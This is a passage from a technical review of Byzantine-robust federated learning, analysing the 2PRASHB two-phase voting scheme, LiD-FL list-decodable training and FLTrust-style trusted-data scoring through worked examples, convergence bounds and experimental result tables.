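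*Holdout SGD* (Azulay, Globerson and colleagues, 2020) proved a version of this approximation for an earlier voting scheme. For convex losses, choosing the update with the lowest loss is the same as choosing the one with the largest inner product, up to an error of βG²γ/2, where β limits how fast the gradient can change and G limits the length of honest updates. *Zeno++* (2019) uses the approximation to avoid computing a loss for every update. Its server instead scores each update by its inner product with a gradient from validation data.

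A candidate's inner product with the honest mean depends on the candidate's length as well as its direction. Suppose the honest mean is (1, 0) and the two candidates are (0.9, 0) and (3, 4). The first is 0.1 from the honest mean and the second is about 4.5 from it, but their inner products with it are 0.9 and 3, so with small steps every honest client would vote for the second.

The curvature of the loss limits this preference for long updates. If the loss has the same curvature h in every direction, the loss after a step along u is

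$$\mathcal{L}(\theta - \gamma u) = \text{constant} + \frac{h\gamma^2}{2}\left\|u - \frac{g}{\gamma h}\right\|^2.$$

The clients therefore choose the candidate closest to g/(γh), a stretched version of the gradient. If γh = 1, the target is the gradient itself, so the candidate with the lower loss is also the one closer to the gradient. With γ = 0.1 and h = 1, the target is (10, 0), and (3, 4) is still closer to it than (0.9, 0). A candidate at (30, 40) would be much farther away and lose. The vote should therefore catch a severe outward attack, because a huge step overshoots and raises the loss on almost any batch.

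Xie and colleagues subtract a penalty for length when they score an update u:

$$\text{score} = \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \gamma u) - \rho\|u\|^2.$$

They reason that a smaller update does less damage if it is faulty. In the example, (0.9, 0) would have the higher score for any ρ above about 0.004. Their experiments use the same learning rate of 0.1 but set ρ = 0.0005, which would be too small. 2PRASHB has no penalty.

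For an operator who cares only about the loss, preferring (3, 4) may not be a mistake, since it lowers the loss more in that round. But the usual convergence proofs require an aggregate close to the honest mean. The loss on honest data also does not measure harm that appears only on other inputs. A backdoor that leaves ordinary predictions unchanged does not lose a candidate any votes, and Azulay and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their scheme's scope.

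### How many honest votes the better model needs

With 35 clients, a model needs 18 votes to be sure of winning. If all Byzantine clients vote for the worse model, the better one has to get all 18 from honest clients:

- 18 of 32 (56%) if three clients are Byzantine;
- 18 of 28 (64%) if seven are;
- 18 of 21 (86%) if 14 are.

An honest majority therefore does not guarantee that the better model wins. With 14 attackers, the worse model can win if four honest clients vote for it by mistake. The table shows how often the better model wins if each honest client votes correctly with the same probability, independently of the others.

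| Chance that an honest client votes correctly | 3 Byzantine | 7 Byzantine | 14 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 40% | 1% |
| 70% | 97% | 81% | 9% |
| 80% | over 99% | 99% | 37% |
| 90% | over 99% | over 99% | 85% |

Batch noise is one reason why honest clients make mistakes. To first order, a client's vote is the sign of a single noisy number, $g_i \cdot (R - Q)$. Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, study votes of this kind in a method where clients send only the sign of each coordinate of their gradient. Let S be the size of the true value divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the chance of a wrong sign is at most

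$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{S}{2\sqrt{3}} \ \text{ for } S \le 1.15, \qquad \frac{2}{9S^2} \ \text{ for larger } S.$$

At S = 0.5, this allows up to 36% wrong votes, and at S = 1.5 up to 10%. If honest clients erred that often, the better model would win against 14 attackers 3% of the time at S = 0.5 and 85% of the time at S = 1.5. S grows with the square root of the batch size, so going from 0.5 to 1.5 takes nine times as many examples. Yi and colleagues trained with batches of three. Using 27 examples for the vote would improve it with little extra computation, because computing a loss takes much less work than computing a gradient.

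A lower learning rate does not make the vote less reliable. It shrinks the difference between the two models' losses, but it shrinks the noise in that difference by the same factor, as long as each client tests both models on the same batch.

The vote also avoids a problem that distance-based filters have in high dimensions. In the earlier million-parameter example, noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate put each honest update about 1,000 from the honest mean. But only the noise in the direction of R − Q affects a vote, and its standard deviation is 1. If the true gradient has length 100 and the cosine of its angle with R − Q is 0.1, then S is 10 and honest clients vote wrongly at most 0.2% of the time.

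Attackers can respond by pushing at right angles to the gradient. S is then near zero, so the honest clients vote nearly at random and the Byzantine votes usually decide the outcome. Such a push raises the loss little at first, but the pushes can add up over many rounds.

Cambus and colleagues' yardstick bounds the damage from a single wrong vote. Both candidates are averages of n − f updates, so both lie in the ball around all the possible honest means. If b is at most f, the true honest mean lies there too, and each candidate is at most twice the radius away from it. A wrong vote therefore does little harm when the updates are similar, because the ball is small. If distant attackers make the ball huge, a wrong vote could be disastrous, but the two candidates' losses then usually differ so much that few honest clients would choose wrongly.

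### When honest clients disagree

Larger batches do not help if honest clients vote differently because their data differ. Suppose the spread in the 11-number example comes entirely from differences in the clients' data, so each honest client's new batch gives the same gradient as before. The clients with positive gradients then vote for the inner candidate, and those with negative gradients vote for the outer one.

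In the hidden case, the honest clients have gradients of −7, −5, −1, 0, 1, 3.5 and 4.5. Three vote for each candidate and one is indifferent. The four attackers vote for the inner candidate, which wins with at least seven of the 11 votes although its error is twice that of the plain average. In the outward case, five honest clients vote for the correct inner candidate, while one honest client and the four attackers vote for the outer one. The result of this five-to-five tie depends on the client with a gradient of 0, which has no reason to prefer either model.

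The vote fails in the hidden case because all clients' votes count equally, however much the outcome affects each client. The clients at −7 and −5 would gain far more from the outer candidate than the others would lose, but their votes carry no extra weight. Bernstein and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its mean is 4.1, but its sign is negative nine times out of ten. If one honest client in ten had a gradient of 50 and the rest had −1, the honest clients would vote nine to one for the candidate that raises their average loss, even with no attackers and no noise.

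A majority vote follows the median client, but training aims to lower the mean loss. *Distributed Training with Heterogeneous Data* (2019) analyses this mismatch for sign voting, where the vote in each coordinate gives the sign of the median gradient. When the median and mean of the clients' gradients differ, the analysis guarantees only that training reaches a model where the gradient is no larger than a constant that depends on the gap between them.

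If the server asked each client for the difference between its losses on the two models, instead of a vote, and averaged the answers, one Byzantine client could decide the outcome alone by reporting a difference of a billion. The server would need a robust rule for combining these reports, and taking the sign of their median gives the same result as the majority vote.

Differences in data also make the errors persistent. A client with rare data may vote for the wrong model in most rounds, so its mistakes do not average out as those from batch noise do. The probabilities in the table above are too optimistic in that case because they assume independent errors.

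### Why there are only two candidates

Yi and colleagues do not let the server run, say, five filters and offer five models, because honest clients might split their votes between similar good models. Suppose there are two good candidates and one bad one, and 14 of 35 clients are Byzantine. If the 21 honest clients split 11 to 10, the bad model wins with 14 votes. With two good models of equal quality, a bad one can win this way once about a third of the clients are Byzantine. With three, the threshold falls to about a quarter.

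This problem comes from giving each client a single vote. Azulay and colleagues let voters support many candidates. A random group of clients proposes updates, and each client in a second random group tests every proposal on its own data. If a third of the clients are Byzantine, each voter endorses the best two thirds of the proposals, and the server averages those that at least two thirds of the voters endorse. A malicious proposal then needs the support of about half of the honest voters, even if every Byzantine voter endorses it.

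More candidates also require more communication. In the MNIST experiment by Azulay and colleagues, each voter had to download about 30 proposed updates. 2PRASHB sends each client two candidate models, however many clients take part. As written, the algorithm also sends the winner again at the start of the next round, so a client downloads three models per round instead of one. The server could cut this to two by announcing which candidate won, since every client that took part already has both. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, downloads per client would then rise from 4 to 8 megabytes per round. The vote itself adds one bit to each client's upload.

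The extra waiting may be a greater burden than the extra data, because each round has a second exchange of messages and phones that sent an update may go offline before the vote.

### The missing convergence proof

Yi and colleagues prove that training converges when the server uses the inner filter alone, and leave the theory of the two-phase scheme to future work. The standard analysis requires a single rule whose error is bounded by κ or λ in every round, but 2PRASHB sometimes adopts the output of the outer filter, which has no such bound.

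Other voting schemes do have proofs. In *FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025), clients also choose between two versions of a model. The server picks a random direction, each client tests whether a small move forwards or backwards gives the lower loss, and the shared model takes a fixed-size step whichever way the majority votes. Cai, Chen and Zhu prove that the loss falls towards a limit exponentially with the number of steps. The proof assumes that the gradient shrinks only as the model approaches the lowest loss, and that batch noise reverses an honest client's vote less than half the time.

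But the FeedSign proof does not apply to 2PRASHB. Byzantine clients in FeedSign can only cast false votes, while in 2PRASHB they also help shape both candidates, so they can choose updates that make the vote close or leave neither candidate good.

The proof by Azulay and colleagues allows attackers to propose updates. It applies to strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, and to clients that all draw on the same data. Even then, part of the error bound does not shrink with more rounds. This part is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where m is the number of examples each voter uses, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

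Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, a later scheme by several of the same researchers as 2PRASHB, analyse the vote itself. They assume that each honest client estimates any model's loss to within η with probability p. The vote fails if it rejects the best candidate although every other candidate's loss is at least 2η higher. With two candidates, an honest client votes correctly in that situation with probability at least p², and the chance of failure is at most

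$$\exp\left(-\frac{2\,\big(p^2 (n-b) - n/2\big)^2}{n-b}\right), \quad \text{provided that } p^2 > \frac{n}{2(n-b)}.$$

For 35 clients, p has to exceed 0.74 with three attackers, 0.79 with seven and 0.91 with 14. If p is 0.99, the bound on the chance of failure is 0.0006% for three attackers, 0.09% for seven and 40% for 14. These bounds are pessimistic, because if honest clients erred independently, the actual chance of failure with 14 attackers would be below 0.1%. But the proof sums the bounds over all rounds, and with seven attackers the total over 1,500 rounds is more than 100%, so the proof gives no guarantee.

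The same reasoning suggests a possible theorem about 2PRASHB when all clients draw on the same data. As long as the vote does not fail, the winner's loss is at most 2η above that of the inner candidate. If b is at most f, the scheme could then never do much worse in a round than the inner filter would from the same starting point. Proving that it does better than the inner filter under hidden attacks would require a guarantee for the outer filter, which would have to assume that the attackers' updates are closer together than any f honest ones. When clients have different data, even the first half of the argument fails, because the honest clients no longer estimate the same loss.

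## What the experiments on the two-phase scheme show

2PRASHB has no convergence proof, so the evidence for it comes from the simulations Yi and colleagues published with it. They simulated 35 clients, of which 3, 7 or 14 were Byzantine. Most runs used a 5% sample of FEMNIST, about 40,000 images of handwritten characters in 62 classes. The clients trained a small network with two convolutional layers for 1,500 rounds, using batches of three images, a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 0.99. Each accuracy is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

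In the uniform version of the data, every client samples equally from all 62 classes. In the heterogeneous version, each client has its own random mix of classes. By the paper's formula, two images from the same client show the same character about 91% of the time, so a typical client holds mostly one character. A smaller experiment used CIFAR-10 with uniform data, seven attackers and 300 training images per client.

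The Byzantine clients always voted for the model with the higher loss. Their updates came from one of seven attacks. Four were label flipping, sign flipping, the Gaussian attack with vectors of ordinary length, and the calibrated omniscient attack, in which all attackers send the same vector. The other three were:

- Fall of empires: all attackers send −0.1 times the honest mean.
- Scaled variance: all attackers send the mean shifted by 20 standard deviations in every coordinate.
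- PGA: all attackers send the honest mean plus a shift against its sign in every coordinate, with a size tailored to the server's rule. Yi and colleagues ran this attack only on heterogeneous data.

### Uniform data with 14 attackers

The main results compare the two-phase scheme, in its 1-center and 1-mean forms, with six single rules. All figures are test accuracies in percent.

| Rule | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Gaussian | Omniscient | Fall of empires | Scaled variance | Worst |
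|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56 | 4 | 79 | 0 | 79 | 32 | 0 |
| Geometric median | 64 | 46 | 79 | 0 | 74 | 7 | 0 |
| Centred clipping | 58 | 45 | 64 | 20 | 26 | 26 | 20 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 50 | 45 | 54 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 51 | 39 | 55 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Krum | 53 | 36 | 47 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Two-phase, 1-center | 74 | 62 | 76 | 79 | 74 | 76 | 62 |
| Two-phase, 1-mean | 73 | 61 | 76 | 79 | 73 | 75 | 61 |

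The two-phase scheme's worst results are 62% and 61%, while the best single rule's worst result is 20%. The single rules also show the conflict that motivated the scheme. The plain mean reaches 79% under fall of empires but 0% under the omniscient attack. Centred clipping reaches at most 20% under the omniscient attack and only 26% under fall of empires.

A worst-case score depends on which attacks are included and how strong they are. The mean does well under fall of empires because the attack's factor of 0.1 is too small to reverse it. Liu and colleagues used a larger factor in their tests of LiD-FL, which comes to 1.65 for 14 attackers among 35. With that factor, a convolutional network trained using the mean reached 5% accuracy on FEMNIST.

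Some of the baselines were also weaker than they could have been. Yi and colleagues approximated the geometric median with a single iteration. Suppose there is no noise, so that 21 honest clients send g and 14 omniscient attackers send −4g. The true geometric median is g, because most of the updates equal g. One iteration from the plain mean, −g, only reaches about −0.54g, which still moves the model backwards. Yi and colleagues also started centred clipping from zero in every round instead of from the previous aggregate.

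The comparison also omits nearest-neighbour mixing, an obvious rival, even though Yi and colleagues discuss the method and take their heterogeneity setting from Allouah and colleagues' paper on it.

### Fewer attackers and more varied data

The two-phase scheme still does best in the worst case when there are fewer attackers, on heterogeneous data and on CIFAR-10. Centred clipping is the best single rule in every row of this table. Yi and colleagues give a more detailed version of the table in their appendix.

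| Data | Attackers | Best single rule, worst case | Two-phase, 1-center | Two-phase, 1-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, uniform | 3 | 60% | 76% | 76% |
| FEMNIST, uniform | 7 | 49% | 73% | 75% |
| FEMNIST, uniform | 14 | 20% | 62% | 61% |
| FEMNIST, heterogeneous | 3 | 43% | 78% | 82% |
| FEMNIST, heterogeneous | 7 | 25% | 69% | 72% |
| FEMNIST, heterogeneous | 14 | 12% | 30% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 7 | 29% | 46% | 47% |

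With 14 attackers and heterogeneous data, the scheme's worst case falls to 30% and 35%, and results vary widely between attacks. The next table gives the results for this setting and includes standard deviations across the five runs where they exceed ten points.

| Attack | Do attackers send one identical vector? | Mean | Best robust single rule | Two-phase, 1-center | Two-phase, 1-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
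| Label flipping | no | 57% | 55% | 44% | 43% ± 12 |
| Sign flipping | no | 7% | 23% | 30% ± 26 | 35% ± 22 |
| Gaussian | no | 79% | 78% | 74% | 74% |
| Omniscient | yes | 0% | 13% | 76% | 75% |
| Fall of empires | yes | 79% | 57% | 54% ± 17 | 55% ± 16 |
| Scaled variance | yes | 37% | 19% | 77% | 78% |
| PGA | yes | 3% | 28% | 77% | 77% |

The plain mean beats the two-phase scheme under three of the seven attacks in this table: label flipping, Gaussian noise and fall of empires. Under sign flipping, the scheme leads the best robust rule by 7 to 12 points, but five runs with standard deviations above 20 are not enough to establish that lead. The scheme's large, reliable leads are all against attackers who send identical vectors.

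### What the second filter and the vote add

Yi and colleagues ran one ablation, with seven attackers on uniform FEMNIST data. It compares the full scheme with single-phase training with the inner filter alone. The mean's results in the same setting are included for comparison.

| Attack | Mean | One phase, 1-center | One phase, 1-mean | Two phases, 1-center | Two phases, 1-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
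| Label flipping | 74% | 78% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Sign flipping | 53% | 76% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Gaussian | 80% | 79% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Omniscient | 0% | 12% | 1% | 80% | 79% |
| Fall of empires | 81% | 75% | 77% | 79% | 79% |
| Scaled variance | 62% | 54% | 57% | 73% | 75% |

The second phase raises accuracy by nearly 70 points or more against the omniscient attack, by about 18 points against scaled variance, and by a small amount against fall of empires. It changes accuracy by at most two points against the other three attacks, in which the attackers' updates differ from one another.

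The pattern is the same on CIFAR-10. The two-phase scheme reached 57% and 56% under the omniscient attack, against 37% for the best single rule, and 46% and 49% under scaled variance, against 29%. Under the other four attacks, it was within two percentage points of the best single rule.

The scheme also did well in some other settings against attackers who do not send identical vectors. On uniform FEMNIST data with 14 attackers, it beat each single rule by at least nine points under label flipping and 15 under sign flipping. On heterogeneous data under sign flipping, it beat them by 23 points with three attackers and by at least 19 with seven. None of these settings has an ablation, so the inner filter alone may account for the gains.

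### Identical attackers are easy to remove

When all attackers send the same vector and f equals the number of attackers, the outer filter removes all of their vectors and returns exactly the honest mean.

In describing PGA, Yi and colleagues note that 2PRASHB can easily remove identical malicious updates, and they drop one step of the attack to save computing time. PGA is therefore not usefully tailored to the two-phase scheme. It searches for the size of shift that does the most damage, but the outer filter removes identical updates at every size. An attacker who knew the scheme, as the usual threat model assumes, would make the updates differ.

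The server could also stop these four attacks by deleting identical updates sent by several clients and averaging the rest. This much simpler defence would recover the honest mean in every round, without a second filter or a vote. It would be useless against an attacker who adds a little noise to each copy, but the experiments do not show how much noise the two-phase scheme can withstand either.

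Because one candidate is the honest mean under all four of these attacks, the results do give some information about the vote. On heterogeneous data with 14 attackers, accuracy was 75–78% under three of them but only 54–55% under fall of empires. The likely reason is the other candidate. Under the omniscient attack, the inner filter can return a vector that moves the model backwards, and nearly every honest client can see that the resulting model is worse. Under fall of empires, if all 14 copies and seven honest updates pass the inner filter, the result is

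$$\frac{7g - 14 \times 0.1g}{21} \approx 0.27g,$$

assuming that the seven honest updates average to g. This candidate still points forwards. But the seven honest clients that the filter keeps may hold only a few of the 62 characters, and they have reason to prefer a model that fits their own data. The attackers need only four honest votes to win. Yi and colleagues do not report how often each candidate won, which would have tested this directly.

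### Results that the descriptions do not explain

The inner filter is meant to stop outward attacks, but it failed in the ablation. With seven attackers, the omniscient attack sends −9g, which is ten times the length of g from the honest mean. One-phase training reached only 12% and 1%. In the same setting, Krum reached 52%, about its usual level, so it was probably still selecting honest updates.

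One possible explanation is that some honest updates were much noisier than others. The 1-mean filter ranks possible centres as a common variant of Krum does, but it then averages the centre's 28 nearest updates. Suppose the centre is honest, and seven of the honest updates are so noisy that they lie farther from it than the attackers do. The filter then drops those seven and keeps all seven attackers. If the other 21 honest updates average to g, it returns

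$$\frac{21g - 7 \times 9g}{28} = -1.5g.$$

Krum would return the honest centre and the model would continue to learn, while the filter would push the model backwards. Yi and colleagues do not test this explanation or offer another. The failure does not contradict their theorem, because for 35 clients and f = 7 the guarantee allows an error of about 1.6 standard deviations of the honest updates, which can be larger than the gradient when batches contain three images.

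The scaled-variance results are harder to explain. A shift of 20 standard deviations in every coordinate puts the malicious vector 20 times as far from the mean as a typical honest update. Among 35 updates, none can be more than six times the typical distance from their mean, so a wide gap would separate the malicious vectors from the honest updates. Krum would then never select a malicious vector, and the 1-mean inner filter would return exactly the honest mean. Yet Krum scored 5% with only three attackers, and one-phase training with seven attackers did worse than the plain mean.

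The attack that Yi and colleagues ran was therefore probably much weaker than the one they describe. Its name suggests a possible explanation, which is that the code multiplied the variance by 20 instead of the standard deviation. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.01 would then shift by 0.002, a fifth of a standard deviation. That would make it a hidden attack, which would fit the damage to Krum and the medians. The two-phase scheme's result of about 75% would then be evidence that it succeeds against hidden attackers, though only ones who all send the same vector.

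Liu and colleagues' experiments have the opposite mismatch. The paper describes its version of this attack as a tiny change within the honest variance, but the results are what one would expect from a large shift. With 14 attackers and a convolutional network, the attack reduced the mean to 0% but left the coordinate-wise median at 36% and a rule that limits the length of updates at 70%. The two papers used different training settings, but neither published description reliably describes what the attackers sent.

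### Hidden attackers who spread out

The experiments do not test a hidden attack in which each attacker adds its own noise to a shared harmful shift. If all honest updates were equally noisy, the two filters would complement each other fairly well. The outer filter would remove attackers with less noise than the honest clients, because they would form the tightest group, and the inner filter would remove attackers with more noise, because they would lie farther out.

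Honest clients are rarely equally noisy, however, and this leaves a gap. Suppose 14 honest updates each lie 1 unit from the honest mean and seven lie 3 units away, all in unrelated directions. The 14 attackers share a shift of 1 unit, and each adds noise of 1.5 units. With f = 14, the filters do the following:

- The outer filter finds that the 14 quiet honest updates are the tightest group and discards them. The attackers make up 14 of the remaining 21 updates, so the result shifts by 0.67.
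- The inner filter starts from a quiet honest update and keeps the other 13. It then adds seven attackers, because they are closer than the noisy honest clients. The result shifts by 0.33.

A plain mean would shift by 0.40, so even a perfect vote could improve on it only slightly, and a wrong vote would make the shift much larger. Of the attacks tested, sign flipping and label flipping are closest to this kind, because each attacker's update has its own noise. On heterogeneous data with 14 attackers, they also produced the scheme's lowest scores.

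As of December 2026, no independent test of 2PRASHB appears to have been published. Liu and colleagues used FEMNIST and 35 clients again for LiD-FL, but compared it only with the mean, the two medians and the rule that limits length. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (July 2026) compares seven aggregation rules but includes neither the two-phase scheme nor its filters. Yi and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could check the strength of the scaled-variance attack and add noise to the identical vectors.

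## Longer lists of models and trusted data

A vote between two models works only if a majority of the voters are honest. An attacker who can easily register fake clients, like the sybils that FoolsGold targets, may outnumber the honest ones. To keep training, the server then has to hold several models at once or have some trusted data.

### A short list that contains a good answer

Suppose three clients send 0, three send 10 and three send 20, and only three of the nine are honest. If the honest clients agree, any of the three groups could be theirs, so no rule can reliably pick the right value, but the list 0, 10, 20 must contain it.

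Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, call this approach list-decodable learning. An algorithm succeeds if it outputs at most m answers and at least one of them is within a chosen error of the truth. Let γ now stand for the share of the data that is honest, instead of the learning rate. Attackers can fake a copy of the honest data for every further share γ that they control, so the list needs at least ⌊1/γ⌋ answers, the whole part of 1/γ. For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues proved that a list of order 1/γ is enough. Its best answer has an error of order

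$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\gamma)}{\gamma}},$$

where σ² limits the variance of the honest data in any direction.

Their explanation resembles the division into hidden and outward attacks. Fake data close to the honest data can bias an estimate only a little. Fake data that would bias it more look different, so the algorithm can separate them into a cluster with its own entry on the list. The proof requires at least d/γ data points, where d is the number of dimensions and γ is the honest share. If each client's update counts as one point, a model with a million parameters and an honest share of 0.2 would need at least five million clients.

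The learner still has to choose an answer from the list, and a small set of trusted data can help. Charikar and colleagues call this setting semi-verified learning, and they expect on the order of log m trusted examples to be enough to choose among m answers. However, the result can only be as good as the best answer on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced lists of low accuracy, so choosing from them with trusted data also gave poor results.

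### LiD-FL

LiD-FL, by Liu and colleagues, applies the idea to federated learning. The server keeps a list of q models, and each round runs as follows:

1. The server picks one model from the list and one client, both at random, and sends the model to the client.
2. The client trains the model on its own data and returns the update. A Byzantine client returns anything it likes.
3. The server adds the updated model to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
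4. The server sends the whole list to all clients, and each client votes for one model. Honest clients vote for the model with the lowest loss on data they have set aside for validation.
5. The server drops the model with the fewest votes.

After the last round, each client can test the final list on its own data and use the model it prefers.

The length of the list decides whether attackers can vote a good model off it. With n clients and q + 1 candidates, the average number of votes per candidate is n/(q + 1), so a model with more votes than that cannot come last. If all γn honest clients vote for the same model, it is safe when

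$$\gamma n > \frac{n}{q+1}, \quad \text{or} \quad q + 1 > \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The smallest whole number q that satisfies this is ⌊1/γ⌋. For γ = 0.4, 1/γ is 2.5 and q is 2. With 35 clients, the good model has 14 honest votes, and the 21 attackers cannot give 14 or more votes to each of two rivals. For γ = 0.2, 1/γ and q are both 5. A list of four would be too short, because the 28 attackers could give seven votes to each of four rivals and tie them with the model that the seven honest clients support.

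At these minimum lengths, the good model is certain to stay only if it gets 12 of the 14 honest votes in one case, or six of the seven in the other. A longer list tolerates more mistaken votes from honest clients. With q = 5 and γ = 0.4, six of the 14 honest votes would be enough.

Dropping only one model per round also avoids the vote-splitting that limits 2PRASHB to two candidates, because at least one of two good models always remains.

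### What the convergence theorem guarantees

The theorem rests on the same assumption as the bound for two candidates, that honest clients estimate losses to within η with probability p. Let δ be an upper bound on the chance that a vote drops the best model when it leads by at least 2η. Liu and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δT, the list after T rounds contains a model θ_T for which

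$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_T) - \mathcal{L}^*] \le e^{-cT}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*] + \varepsilon, \qquad c = \frac{\mu\gamma(1-\delta)}{Lq}.$$

Here μ and L are the lower and upper bounds on the curvature of the loss. The remaining error ε is of order q(ηL + σ²)/(μγ), where σ² is now an upper bound on the gradient noise. More rounds do not reduce ε, because each vote may replace the best model with one that is up to 2η worse.

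The ratio γ/q in the exponent is the chance of a useful round, in which the server picks the best model and an honest client. It is 0.2 for γ = 0.4 and q = 2, but only 0.04 for γ = 0.2 and q = 5. A longer list makes votes safer but slows training, because useful rounds become rarer.

A smaller η requires more validation data. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the paper's formula requires about 1,060 validation examples per client to keep the error to at most 0.1 with probability 99%. Halving the error requires four times as many. The clients in the paper's experiments on handwritten characters had about 200 each.

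The failure probability δT grows with the number of rounds, and δ shrinks only as more clients vote. With p = 0.99 and 21 attackers among 35 clients, the proof's inequality gives an upper bound of 59% on δ, so after two rounds the bound on δT exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Reducing the total failure probability over 1,500 rounds to 1% would take about 800 clients with the same proportion honest.

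The theorem also requires a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and clients whose data all come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues leave relaxing these requirements to future work. The data requirement would be harder to relax, because differences between clients' data can split the honest clients' votes.

### LiD-FL with 60% malicious clients

The main experiments used FEMNIST, 35 clients with identically distributed data, and 1,500 rounds. The table gives accuracy in percent for a convolutional network with 21 malicious clients. Under "Worst", attackers vote for the model with the highest loss. Under "Random", each attacker votes at random for any model except the one with the lowest loss.

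| Method | Label flipping | Sign flipping | Gaussian | Omniscient | Inner-product manipulation | A Little Is Enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24 | 5 | 33 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 14 | 5 | 34 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Geometric median | 33 | 5 | 19 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Norm bounding | 6 | 5 | 78 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| LiD-FL, Worst vote | 72 | 73 | 71 | 73 | 72 | 72 |
| LiD-FL, Random vote | 73 | 75 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 60 |

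Norm bounding, which limits the length of each update, beats LiD-FL under the Gaussian noise attack. On CIFAR-10, all four baselines beat LiD-FL under this attack, with 57–63% accuracy compared with 51%. Random noise largely cancels when the server averages many updates, but LiD-FL uses only one client's update per round, and that update is honest only 40% of the time.

The baselines fail under the other attacks, as expected, because none of them is designed to withstand a malicious majority. A comparison with a method that uses trusted server data would have been more informative, but Liu and colleagues discuss such methods without testing them.

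Stronger voting attacks than these two are also possible. Under the Worst vote, all 21 attackers back one model, so the third candidate gets no malicious votes and is likely to be eliminated. To eliminate the best model, attackers would split their votes between its two rivals. The Random vote comes closer to this but leaves the split to chance. It did the most damage when combined with A Little Is Enough, where accuracy fell from 72% to 60%.

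Longer lists gave more consistent results. Under label-flipping and sign-flipping attacks, lists of two to five models all reached 72–75% accuracy, but the standard deviation across five runs fell from 2–4 points with two models to at most 2 points with five.

The paper reports a lowest accuracy of 58% with 80% malicious clients, but these results need checking. Four of the six LiD-FL entries, and every entry for the mean and the two medians, are identical to those for 60% malicious clients, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The results for logistic regression, a simpler model, do not have this problem. LiD-FL reached 49–55% accuracy there with 80% malicious clients and 55–57% with 60%.

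In an appendix, Liu and colleagues have all clients train, and they replace the single random update with a filtered average. One version finds the tightest group of updates whose size equals the number of honest clients, averages the group, removes it and repeats. The server then picks one of these averages at random. This raised accuracy in most tests but lowered it for the convolutional network under the omniscient and A Little Is Enough attacks.

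### Scoring updates against the server's own gradient

If the server has trusted data, it can judge updates without asking the clients. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give it about 100 clean examples, the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on these examples to get its own update g₀. It gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score and combines the updates as

$$t_i = \max(0, \cos(g_i, g_0)), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j} \sum_i t_i\, \frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\, g_i.$$

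Updates that point away from g₀ get no weight, and the server rescales the others to the length of g₀. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0) and an honest client sends (3, 4). Its trust score is 0.6, and its rescaled update is (0.6, 0.8). An attacker that sends (600, −800) also scores 0.6, and its update becomes (0.6, −0.8). With nine such attackers and one honest client, the aggregate is (0.6, −0.64). It still has a positive component along g₀, but the attackers control the component perpendicular to g₀.

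Attackers who can predict g₀ can also gain more weight than honest clients. If noise leaves honest updates with a similarity of only 0.2 to g₀, an attacker with a similarity of 0.7 gets 3.5 times the weight of an honest client.

Cao and colleagues proved that, for strongly convex losses, the final error stays bounded for any number of malicious clients. The bound is of order √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N the number of root examples, so it is very loose for a large network with 100 root examples. The bound also does not improve with more honest clients, so the theorem does not show that they help.

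On unevenly divided MNIST data, a model trained only on the server's 100 examples reached 79% accuracy. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, FLTrust reached 94–95% under every attack tested, compared with 96% for plain averaging without an attack. In one set of MNIST tests, it remained accurate with as many as 90% of clients malicious. Across six datasets, Cao and colleagues report that FLTrust withstood an attack designed specifically against it with about 40% to just over 60% of clients malicious.

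These results depend on a representative root dataset. The next table shows accuracy as Cao and colleagues drew a growing share of the root examples from a single class. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then under the worst attack.

| Root examples from one class | MNIST, uneven data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (representative) | 95%, 94% | 82%, 80% |
| 40% | 94%, 92% | 82%, 73% |
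| 60% | 92%, 87% | 79%, 32% |
| 80% | 89%, 10% | 10%, 10% |

On MNIST with 60% of the examples from one digit, training without attackers still works well, and attacks reduce accuracy only to 87%. When that share rises to 80%, accuracy without attackers is still 89%, but attackers can reduce it to the level of random guessing. High accuracy without attackers therefore doesn't show that training can withstand an attack.

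*FoggyTrust* (2026) applies the same scoring within groups of ten clients. This helped against manipulated updates, but not against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to the paper, it failed there because gradients from wrong labels look plausible and because a few highly trusted malicious clients have more influence in a small group. With all 100 clients in one group, FLTrust itself withstood label flipping.

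### Ranking models by their loss

In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) use the server's own data to measure loss directly. The server tests each client's trained model on this data and ranks the models from lowest to highest loss. It starts with the best model and averages in the others in order, as long as the loss of the average keeps falling.

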